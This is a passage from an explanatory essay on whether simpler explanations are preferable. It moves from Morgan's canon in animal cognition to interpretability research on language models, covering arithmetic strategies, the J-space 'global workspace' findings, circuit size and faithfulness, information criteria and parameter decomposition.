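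Brea and colleagues call the second model simple associative learning and regard mental time travel as a higher process. Their ranking holds under most of the nine definitions. For example, replaying whole episodes takes more computation than adjusting a preference, and associative learning is more common among animals. If we could use simplicity to choose between hypotheses, we should be able to do so here.

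Voudouris, drawing on earlier critics, argues that neither the apparent prevalence of associative learning nor its evolutionary age justifies preferring simple explanations. Associative learning may look widespread partly because researchers have accepted it wherever it fits the data. If so, using its prevalence to justify that preference is circular. The argument from evolutionary age assumes that evolution keeps adding more sophisticated systems, but lineages can lose abilities. The flightless cormorant, for example, descends from birds that could fly. Complex traits can also evolve more than once, as the placenta did in mammals, reptiles and some fish.

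An argument from probability also fails, because it compares the wrong hypotheses. An animal is at least as likely to have associative learning as to have both associative learning and mental time travel, since that is true of any two traits. But the alternative to having both is having associative learning *without* mental time travel, and which of these is more common is an empirical question that the rules of probability can't settle. If 100 species had associative learning and 60 of them also had mental time travel, "both" would be the better guess about a species picked from the 100.

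### Critics, defenders and a compromise

Such problems have led several philosophers to reject the canon outright. In 2008 Simon Fitzpatrick argued for abandoning it and judging each explanation on the evidence, without accepting either one if the evidence doesn't favour it. Accepting a wrong explanation by default also does lasting damage, because researchers design their next experiments around it. In 2013 Cameron Buckner criticised the human side of the comparison, coining the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of what people do. An animal that solves a problem by habit may then seem to fall short of human thought, although a person might have solved it the same way.

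The canon's defenders usually make a weaker claim than the one its critics attack. Cecilia Heyes published a qualified defence of associative learning in 2012, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites her in support of using the canon case by case. If we already know that a species learns by association but have yet to show that it can reason about causes, researchers should rule out association first. This order is sensible, but it doesn't make association the likelier cause, since an animal with both abilities may use either.

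Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend Morgan's own reasoning, which most philosophers have considered fatally flawed. They trace it to the assumptions that any organism with a higher faculty also has a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. These assumptions would support the canon because, if the lower faculty already produces a behaviour, a higher one would add no advantage for that behaviour, so the behaviour gives no reason to think that the higher one evolved. Even if both assumptions are true, the animal might have evolved the higher faculty for some other purpose, so the argument shows only that the behaviour is poor evidence for it. Clatterbuck and Sober say that their main goal is to locate the argument within Morgan's framework, not to defend the canon.

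*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 220 comparative psychologists. About half indicated that the canon, or the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, is useful for designing control experiments. The respondents did not appear to think that the canon itself draws that distinction, although published discussions often treat it that way. The survey cannot show that the canon leads to true conclusions, but it suggests that some philosophical criticism of the canon is aimed at a rule that working scientists do not follow.

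Voudouris bases a compromise on the same observation. Simplicity may help researchers generate hypotheses, but they should not use it to select one. He compares simplicity to the economist's perfectly competitive market, a useful idealization even though no real market meets its conditions. Alternative explanations are hard to think of. For example, researchers had studied episodic memory in the crow family for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative model. Asking "could something simpler do this?" narrows the search, because most measures of simplicity have a lowest value, such as no learning at all, but no highest value.

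The compromise keeps what is useful in the canon, but researchers can still end up selecting the simpler explanation through their choice of what to test. If they look only for simpler rivals, they will run one control experiment after another on the hypothesis of mental time travel and try less hard to refute its associative rival. Voudouris partly guards against this by recommending that researchers use many different idealizations, including ones unrelated to simplicity. Researchers studying the caching birds should also ask what a jay with episodic memory could do that the Plastic Caching Model could not. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, an introduction to a journal's special section, goes further and doubts that general principles like the canon will bring progress.

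### The nine definitions applied to language models

Voudouris wrote his list for animals and does not apply it to language models, so the judgments that follow are our own. A model's answer to "36+59=" could be explained by saying that it recalls the sum from a table of 10,000 entries, or that it adds digit by digit and carries. We ask which explanation is simpler.

Three of the definitions depend on ancestry or on spread across species, so they mostly don't carry over to language models. For *ubiquity*, we could count models instead of species, but most language models are transformers trained on overlapping text, so twenty models that share a method are not twenty independent cases. We would also have to know which methods they use, which is what we set out to discover. *Recency* could mean that a process appeared earlier in training. We can measure that, but it can mislead us about the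 finished model. In the small networks that learned clock arithmetic, for example, the memorised answers came first but did not last. *Cladistic* simplicity applies in one special case. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, so the chat model starts from the base model's parameters and may inherit its methods, whereas a new model trained from random numbers inherits only a design.

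The obvious substitute for *biological process* simplicity is the electricity a computer uses. This doesn't help us choose between recall and carrying as explanations, because a standard transformer performs the same number of multiplications to produce its next token after "36+59=" whether it recalls the answer or works it out by carrying. Energy use does distinguish answering at once from writing out the steps, because every extra token requires another run through the layers.

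We can still apply the *anthropomorphic* definition, and it favours the explanation that a model adds by carrying, as people learn to do at school. Claude 3.5 Haiku is evidence against that choice, because it described the school method but added in a different way.

The other four definitions concern how a process works or what it takes to learn it, so they carry over more easily:

- *Computational*: the table saves steps and carrying saves storage, so the verdict depends on whether we care more about time or memory.
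- *Ontological*: the table involves one operation and carrying involves several, provided that we can agree on what counts as one sub-process. Counting parts raises difficulties of its own.
- *Representational*: both explanations need only representations of numbers, so this definition gives a tie. It becomes useful when a model replies that it doesn't know who someone is. The model might represent its own lack of knowledge, or it might represent only that the name is unfamiliar.
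- *Minimal experience*: carrying is simpler, because a model could in principle learn it from far fewer sums than it would need to fill the table.

So even the remaining definitions conflict, and under one of them recall is the less modest explanation, contrary to the usual assumption. Researchers can use the definitions to design experiments, such as leaving certain sums out of training, but the definitions don't justify believing that the model recalls sums from a table before anyone has run those experiments.

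Morgan's two assumptions also look doubtful for trained networks. In the clock-arithmetic networks, the "higher" process arose even though the "lower" one, memorisation, already gave the right answers in training, and the higher process eventually existed without the lower one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that the internal complexity of such networks often falls just as they begin to generalise, so the process that looks more like understanding is then also the more compact one.

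### Attributing too little and too much

The canon has a better case as a guard against anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on why people see minds in machines. They propose the term *linguistic pareidolia* for sensing a mind behind text because the text is coherent, responsive or emotional, much as people see faces in clouds. People reacted the same way in the 1960s to ELIZA, a chatbot that relied on fairly superficial cues.

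This mistake is easier to make with language models than with animals. If a chimpanzee behaves like a person, common ancestry gives us some reason to suspect a shared process. But a language model's training on human writing is enough to explain why it writes like a person, whatever process produced the words, so human-sounding text is weaker evidence of a human-like process than similar behaviour in an ape would be. Weak evidence for a human-like process is not evidence against one, and Freire and colleagues do not conclude that every psychological description of a model is wrong.

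Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an animal lacks an ability it has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of a test of whether dogs can keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they lacked the ability. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

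Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models' trouble with large sums. Tokenizers may group digits into units such as 100 and 99, which makes a sum like "100100100+999999" harder. Performance improved a great deal when researchers reduced this problem. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier errors that the models could not handle numbers would have mistaken a difficulty with the input for a missing ability.

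Their examples of attributing too much include Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave without knowing it. Another example is image classifiers, which sometimes recognised objects more accurately than people. Their accuracy collapsed when researchers changed the pictures in ways that no human observer would notice, because they had relied mostly on superficial features such as textures. Always preferring the lower explanation would have been right about Hans and the classifiers but wrong about the dogs. In all these cases, someone settled the question by changing the test.

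### "Just a next-token predictor"

Some people argue from what a language model is, without testing it. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) discuss arguments of the form "it's just a next-token predictor" and "it's just a machine". They call this "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism"), a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. They object that such arguments rarely specify which capacity the model lacks or show that it lacks it.

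Hussain and colleagues answer the first argument with an intentionally silly parallel, that humans are "just next-child producers" because evolution selected them for reproductive success. They admit that the cases differ, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a collection of online text. The parallel refutes the inference from a simple objective to a simple system, but it gives no reason to think that language models have minds, and they do not claim that it does.

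Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the same inference the *redescription fallacy* and raise two objections to it. First, developers usually train models further after next-token prediction, for instance on responses that people have ranked. Second, the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

The second mistake explains why Morgan's canon doesn't support the phrase "just a next-token predictor". The canon applies only when two processes could each produce the behaviour. Every process that a language model might use to answer "36+59=", including carrying, ends in a prediction of the next token. The phrase describes the model's output and the task it trained on, so it doesn't compete with any account of the steps that produce the output. An example of a competing account is "The model counts how often each word followed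 the preceding ones", which describes a procedure. We can check this account, because if it is true, the model should do badly on sequences with no close match in its training text.

The objection "It's just a machine" has a strong and a moderate form. In the strong form, only humans can think, by definition. Hussain and colleagues consider this logically valid but unproductive, because science often advances by extending concepts, as it did when researchers began to ascribe emotions to animals. In the moderate form, a machine might think, but we should have very strong evidence before saying so. This is close to using the canon to guard against anthropomorphism. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also have the opposite bias of regarding human thought as too special for other creatures, and that many people trust human advisers over algorithms that do as well or better. If both biases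 exist, we would need to know which is stronger in a given case before requiring stronger evidence for one side.

They recommend modesty about human cognition, the same standards for humans and models, and clear empirical benchmarks. The demand for equal standards is persuasive. If a model isn't doing arithmetic when it recalls that six and nine make fifteen, neither is a child who recalls the same fact. The reliance on benchmarks is less convincing when the question is how a model reached its answer. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model may score well because the test items were in its training data or because a superficial pattern correlates with the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner recommend combining carefully controlled tests with interventions on the model's internals.

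### Grades of understanding

If researchers can't give a yes-or-no answer to whether models understand, a scale might be more useful. Beckmann and Queloz propose three grades of understanding and link each to something researchers can look for inside a model.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting different appearances of the same thing. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and its activity peaked only when the bridge was present. Researchers also amplified the feature to see whether it affected the output. The model then named the bridge when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

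*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting such concepts into facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracking changes. *Principled understanding* means finding a principle that unifies many facts, so the model no longer depends on having memorised them. The clock-arithmetic networks are an example.

The main advantage of the scale is that tests could show any grade to be absent. If the bridge feature had responded equally to every famous landmark, or if amplifying it had changed nothing, the case that the model has a concept of this bridge would have failed. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge doubts about the methods for finding features, which sometimes split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts.

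Reaching a higher grade may not require meeting the lower ones, though. A small network trained only on clock arithmetic may have a general procedure for adding and hardly any facts about the world, so it would reach the top grade while largely missing the middle one. A sceptic could also accept every experiment and still refuse to call the result understanding. Beckmann and Queloz describe the structures as functionally analogous to human understanding, and they stress that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes them very unlike us. Their wording is more accurate than "the model understands", and readers can tell from it which experiment to ask about.

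In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more demanding goal, which he called *propositional interpretability*. People explain one another in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or hoping that it will rain. Chalmers wants researchers to be able to explain AI systems the same way, and ideally to keep a running log of what a system believes, wants and considers probable.

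Active features alone would not provide such a log. The Texas features that were active when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Dallas might be part of a belief that Dallas is in Texas, or they might reflect only an association between Dallas and Texas. To support the claim that the model has this belief, researchers could test whether the same internal state also affects its answer to "Is Dallas in Texas?" and whether it treats "Suppose Dallas were in California" differently from a statement that Dallas is in California.

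### A "global workspace" in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic applied a term from the science of consciousness to a structure inside a language model. Bernard Baars proposed *global workspace theory* in the 1980s. It describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors working in parallel. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

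Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with the ability to report. They wanted to find activations that dispose a model to say a particular word at some point, even if it doesn't say it now. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer's vector at that position and later ones:

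J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), over positions t and t′ ≥ t in a thousand prompts.

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, normalising the result, and multiplying that by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts matters because a change that promotes a word in only one context is weak evidence of a general disposition. Each token also has its own direction in the activations. The *J-space*, as Gurnee and colleagues call it, consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activations.

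In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". This result alone is unsurprising, because they had selected these directions for their effect on words. They therefore split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held about 6 or 7 percent of the variance. Swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest at equal strength.

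Another experiment gives better evidence for something like a shared workspace. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked for the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens had identified the direction by its effect on the word "French", so the method did not guarantee an effect on "Franc". Several tasks evidently use the same representation, while ordinary continuation can proceed without it.

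The term "global workspace" implies more than Gurnee and colleagues report, since they say they have not found the full architecture that the theory ascribes to the brain. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers once for each token instead of circulating in loops. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark but list further differences. In people, information enters the workspace abruptly, all or nothing, and the early drafts did not establish this for the J-space. Later analyses found that the middle layers settle quickly on one reading of an ambiguous input, but Dehaene and Naccache still consider the question open. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many overlapped, and further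 analysis suggested about six coherent ideas.

The comparison with the brain also led to new experiments. Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which a person must avoid an obvious response. The researchers gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" from the early part of the workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. Here a psychological term suggested a hypothesis that nobody would otherwise have tested, as Voudouris thinks simplicity can in animal research, and the researchers then used an intervention to determine whether the hypothesis was right.

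A term from psychology also brings associations that the experiments do not support. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers, introduces the work by describing human thoughts that are "consciously accessible". A week later, *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, remarked on headlines announcing that Anthropic had found consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In a second response in the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors regard the results as the most significant evidence of consciousness that research on model internals has produced so far. But they remain very uncertain about whether language models have subjective experience, and uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace. "J-space" is an uglier name, but a reader can accept everything the swaps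 showed about it without deciding whether the model has subjective experience or a workspace.

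## What does it mean to count components or parameters?

Explanations of language models often include a count of the parts involved. Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour of GPT-2 small with 26 attention heads, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer accounted for most of the feedforward blocks' contribution to arithmetic. Whether an explanation with a small count is as simple as it sounds, and whether simplicity is a merit, depends on what the researchers counted and what they want the explanation for.

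### Few parts or few possibilities

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two principles that scientists often treat as one when they judge scientific models, such as a regression equation or a theory of grammar. *Parsimony by components* favours the model with fewer meaningful parts, such as causes, variables or mechanisms. *Parsimony by constraints* favours the model that is compatible with fewer patterns of data.

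The hypothesis that an untested drug has no effect is parsimonious by constraints, because any clear effect would refute it. The hypothesis that the drug has some effect, good or bad, of any size, fits almost every result. Noam Chomsky's theory of universal grammar is parsimonious by components, because it is meant to explain all human languages with one small set of rules instead of a separate set for each.

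The two principles agree when a model's components can adjust to the data. Each variable a researcher adds to a regression is another component, and because its coefficient can take any value, the equation can also fit more patterns. The principles also agree when scientists are unsure about the components. Climate models, for example, contain many disputed assumptions, so a given model is compatible with many outcomes.

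The principles diverge when the components are neither adjustable nor uncertain. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact, which posits many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. Conversely, some nonlinear formulas with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, so they have very few components and hardly any constraints.

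An explanation of a language model can have few components and still rule out very little. "It matches patterns" names one process but is compatible with nearly any set of right and wrong answers. A list of 3,200 neurons, each with a stated pattern, has many more components, but it predicts which sums the model will do worse on when an experimenter silences a particular group. Anyone who prefers the first explanation because it is simpler is counting components without considering how much each explanation rules out.

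### Which kind helps with what?

For prediction, constraints matter more. A constraint that matches the world lets a model learn from few or noisy data, while a wrong one prevents it from ever fitting the true pattern. The traditional worry about loosely constrained models is *overfitting*, in which a model with many parameters fits the noise in its data and then predicts badly. Recent work shows that adding even more parameters can improve prediction again. Dubova and colleagues fit four polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve, and those of degree 3 and 1,000 predict well while those of degree 1 and 20 do not. When a model has far more parameters than data points, many curves pass through the data, and the fitting procedure tends to produce one that generalises. A parameter count therefore doesn't measure how flexible the whole procedure is.

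The number of components matters more for understanding than the number of parameters, because people can keep only a few parts in mind. For example, doctors have used small decision trees to decide which accident victims to treat first. But a large model in which each input involves only a few parameters may be easier to follow than a small one in which every input involves all of them. One model of working memory has thousands of neurons, but readers can understand it by thinking about brain areas instead.

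A model that is easy to understand may misrepresent its subject. Researchers can find that LEGO sets for older children cost more, less or the same, depending on whether their equation includes the number and weight of the pieces. Similarly, a circuit diagram without the backup heads is easier to read but misleading about what happens when the main heads fail.

Simplified models can also misdirect further research. In a computer simulation that Dubova and colleagues describe, artificial scientists with oversimplified models learned more from experiments chosen at random than from experiments designed around those models. Sometimes a model is simple only because there was too little data. Psychologists often report straight-line trends, although few think minds are that simple. A circuit found with a few dozen prompts may likewise look simple because a sample that small could not have revealed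 finer detail.

### The price of a parameter

Two standard formulas put a price on complexity. Suppose a researcher fits a model with k adjustable parameters to n data points, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameter values. The Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

Lower values are better. The term −2 ln L falls as the fit improves, and the other term rises with each parameter. Take two models of the same 1,000 data points:

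| Model | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −520 | 10 + 1,040 = 1,050 | 35 + 1,040 = 1,075 |
| B | 20 | −500 | 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 | 138 + 1,000 = 1,138 |

Model B has the better AIC, but model A has the better BIC. B's 15 extra parameters lower −2 ln L by 40. AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, or 30 in total, which is less than that reduction. BIC adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for each parameter, and the total of about 104 is more than the reduction.

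The criteria favour different models because they serve different purposes. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. BIC approximates how probable the data are under each model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, so it penalises B for the many values that would have fitted badly. A researcher who calls model B "too complex" has to say for which of these purposes.

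Such penalties apply to a researcher's hypotheses, because k counts the ways in which the researcher could adjust a hypothesis to fit the data. When a language model is the thing under study, its billions of parameters are facts to be explained, and their number doesn't make the model a bad or overfitted explanation. Similarly, a physiologist's description of the heart isn't improved by leaving out a valve.

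The parameter count would also not reflect the most important changes in a network. The small networks that learned clock arithmetic had exactly as many parameters when they had memorised their training examples as when they later followed a general rule. The standard derivations of AIC and BIC also assume that the data determine the value of each parameter. This is false of large networks, because many different parameter settings produce the same outputs.

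The penalties do apply to formulas that researchers fit to a network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula with two coefficients to six results about position and name. A third coefficient could only have improved the fit, and a penalty would help to judge whether the improvement justified adding it, though six data points are very few. Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided the problem by comparing their helix with a polynomial that had the same number of terms.

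The researchers who found the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small chose which 26 of the model's 144 heads to include. Training had already fixed everything inside those heads, so they are not 26 adjustable parameters. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads, and specifying one takes about 95 bits, so the number 26 is a poor measure of how large the choice was. With so many candidates, some may score well on a particular batch of prompts by luck, which is a reason to test a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it.

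### Circuit size against faithfulness

A circuit's size means little unless its faithfulness is reported too. Researchers look for something between the whole network, which is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, and the empty circuit, which is as small as possible but does nothing. One circuit is clearly better than another only if it is at least as faithful with fewer parts, or more faithful with no more parts. If one circuit keeps 87 percent of the model's performance with 26 heads and another keeps 80 percent with 20, neither is better until researchers decide how much performance they would give up to use fewer heads.

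Wang and colleagues used two further criteria, *completeness* and *minimality*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state formally in *Evaluating Explanations*. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the performance when only the listed parts are working.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the model leave about the same performance, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small.
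- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference.

The third criterion allows for backup heads. Each one would seem unnecessary in a simpler test because the others can take over for it, but removing the others first shows what it can do. A circuit can therefore be minimal in the sense that every part contributes and still not be the smallest circuit that works.

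Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a circuit cannot always satisfy all the criteria. Improving it on one can make it worse on another. For example, adding backup heads makes a circuit more complete but also larger. Checking every subset is possible only for tiny circuits, so automated searches return approximations. These searches may also return different circuits of similar quality for the same behaviour.

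### Bits instead of parts

Counting components treats them as if they were all the same size. In one small language model, each attention head has 393,216 parameters and each neuron has 1,536. A claim that 40 heads and neurons are enough could therefore refer to one head and 39 neurons, about 450,000 parameters in total, or to 20 of each, about 7.9 million.

Description length uses a common unit, the bit. Under the *minimum description length* principle, the best explanation minimizes the total number of bits needed to state it and whatever it leaves unexplained.

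Suppose researchers have a dictionary of 16,384 features and describe each activation vector by its active features. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, naming one feature takes 14 bits and naming three takes 42, or about 39 if their order doesn't matter. Recording how strongly each one is active might take another 8 bits per feature. If the original vector contains 768 numbers of 16 bits each, it takes 12,288 bits, so describing it with three features seems to save more than 99 percent.

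That comparison leaves out two things that also take bits to describe. The three features will not reproduce the vector exactly, so an exact description must include the error. A reader also needs the dictionary to know what "feature 9,041" refers to. At 768 numbers per feature, the dictionary takes about 201 million bits. Shared among a million vectors, this adds 201 bits to each, several times the number needed to name the three features, but shared among a billion it adds only a fifth of a bit.

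A larger dictionary can shorten the total description if it is used for enough vectors. With 32,768 features, each name takes 15 bits. If two features can then replace three, their names and strengths take 46 bits instead of 66. The larger dictionary itself takes 201 million more bits, so saving 20 bits per vector offsets its size only after about 10 million vectors.

Someone who counted only active features would always choose the bigger dictionary. In the extreme, the dictionary could contain one feature for every vector in the data. Each vector would then need only one active feature, but the dictionary would be as long as the data it was meant to explain. A milder version of this, called *feature splitting*, happens in practice when larger dictionaries replace one broad feature with several narrow ones.

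Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that a 2024 method Ayonrinde helped develop scored features by description length instead of by the number active. They say this avoided unwanted splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. They leave open whether features chosen this way affect what the model does next. No calculation about compressing activations could settle that, because a short code for the activations might include features that later layers ignore.

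Counting bits also requires choices. Storing the dictionary at 8 bits per number would halve its size in bits and increase the error. The result depends on how the researcher weighs size against error, but at least that choice is visible.

### Splitting the parameters themselves

Activations are the results of a computation. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the idea of a short description to the parameters that do the computing. Their starting point was that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that it uses parts with mixed meanings. They wanted to write the network's parameters as a sum of components with three properties:

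- *Faithful*: the components add up to the network's actual parameters.
- *Minimal*: reproducing the network's behaviour on any one input takes as few components as possible.
- *Simple*: each component contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Faithfulness is stricter here than it is for circuits, because two networks with different parameters can behave identically. Requiring components to be simple rules out treating the entire network as a single component, and requiring that only a few be needed for each input rules out treating every parameter as its own component.

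Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but if the network uses them together, they form one component. Removing it should change the output only when the network uses this fact. In three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance, their method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

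*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation the approach needs by starting from the simplest possible pieces of a single matrix. Each piece, called a *rank-one subcomponent*, measures how far the incoming vector points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of another direction to the output. The method then trains the pieces with the goal that as few as possible matter for each input.

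Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 were used. An average of 205 were needed at each position in a text, about 2 percent of those used.

This count depends on what "needed" means. A lax test would switch off every supposedly unneeded subcomponent at once and check the output. Two subcomponents that cancel each other would pass, because removing both changes nothing, although removing only one would change the output. A decomposition could also pass if someone invented a separate component for every text, fitted to give the right output on that text alone, but it would be a giant look-up table that reveals nothing about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore required the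 decomposition to preserve the output when unneeded subcomponents are switched off fully or partly in any combination, and trained it against the combinations that an automated search found most damaging. The invented components would fail this test, because leaving some of them partly on would change the output on other texts.

Their own results fall short of this standard. The divergence between the altered model's probabilities and the original's was 0.83 after a 20-step search for damaging combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of "unneeded" parts still ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts that normally do nothing. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

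Switching on only the 205 needed subcomponents also makes the model less accurate. Its prediction error rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The 205 subcomponents therefore explain something closer to a partly trained version of the model than to the finished one. A stricter threshold for "needed" would lower the count and raise the error, to 3.02 at the strictest setting reported.

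### A comparison in three units

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their subcomponents with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider, more readable network that imitates a model's feedforward blocks, as the second network in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Both methods trade off the number of active parts against accuracy, but their parts differ in kind. A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each feedforward block has two matrices, while a feature in one type of transcoder writes to several layers at once. It is therefore unclear which of these should count as one part.

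The researchers counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed block, and total parameters in the active parts. With each method trained in its usual way, the subcomponents lost less accuracy than the transcoders for a given count under all three, which is better evidence than a comparison in one unit. But the subcomponents were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy its activations layer by layer. When the researchers matched these goals, the clear advantage disappeared, so the result depended partly on the training, although the subcomponents did better on goals they had not been trained for.

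The more basic difficulty is whether to describe the parameters or the computation they perform. The method gives a short list of the parameters that matter for an input, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation. Two subcomponents may each be simple and still interact in a complicated way when a neuron's nonlinear function combines them, so the computation can need a long description even when the list is short. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple such a computation is.

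### Simplicity as a reason to believe

A short explanation is convenient, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it is also more likely to be true, other things being equal. They collect *explanatory virtues*, properties they regard as reliable signs of truth, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Simplicity comes from a list by Thomas Kuhn that also includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The complete trace of a network's arithmetic has other virtues, such as accuracy, but it is not simple.

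They divide simplicity into three measures. *Parsimony* is the number of entities, *conciseness* is the description length in bits, and *K-complexity* (after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov) is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. They consider parsimony the weakest because it is unclear what counts as an entity and because an intricate entity counts the same as a trivial one.

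The measures can give very different results for the two models of addition. A list of all 10,000 two-digit sums at 8 bits each takes 80,000 bits. The 100 one-digit sums take about 500 bits at 5 bits each, and instructions for carrying add a few lines. Carrying is therefore much simpler by conciseness, but almost no simpler by K-complexity, because a program of a few lines can print the whole table. K-complexity would distinguish the two explanations only if the table contained errors that no short program could generate. Although it is the most sophisticated of the three measures, it therefore can't help determine whether an accurate model carries or looks sums up. It also depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can calculate it.

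Conciseness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, similarly depends on a background theory. Knowing trigonometry, for example, lets someone state the Clock procedure in one line instead of a page.

Their definition of *hard to vary*, a virtue they take from the physicist David Deutsch, combines simplicity with fit. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

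If complexity is the number of adjustable parameters and the logarithm is natural, the formula equals AIC divided by −2. AIC and BIC differ in how much fit must improve to justify an added unit of complexity, so the same question arises for this formula.

A sound argument links shortness to truth, but it is narrower than the general claim. In any fixed language, there are at most about a million explanations shorter than 20 bits, so one of them is unlikely to match a large body of data by luck. There are vastly more explanations of 1,000 bits, and some will match by luck. A short explanation that fits therefore deserves more confidence, provided the researcher didn't shorten it by inventing a new vocabulary after seeing the data. The argument doesn't support a short explanation that fits badly or imply that networks are simple inside. Dubova and colleagues likewise conclude that simpler models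 suit some goals and contexts but not others, so preferring them everywhere can hinder scientists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require counting components. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description, a researcher turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proof gets one score for how close that value is to the true accuracy and another for how much computation it takes to check the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the measure promising.

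Suppose we want to guarantee that a network correctly adds any two numbers from 0 to 99. We could run it on all 10,000 pairs without understanding anything about how it works. That gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. If the network finds the last digit and the approximate size by separate paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to, we could instead check the first path on the 100 pairs of units digits and bound the error of the second. We would also have to show that the tens digits don't interfere with the first path. If we can bound that interference only loosely, our proof will guarantee fewer sums than the network gets right.

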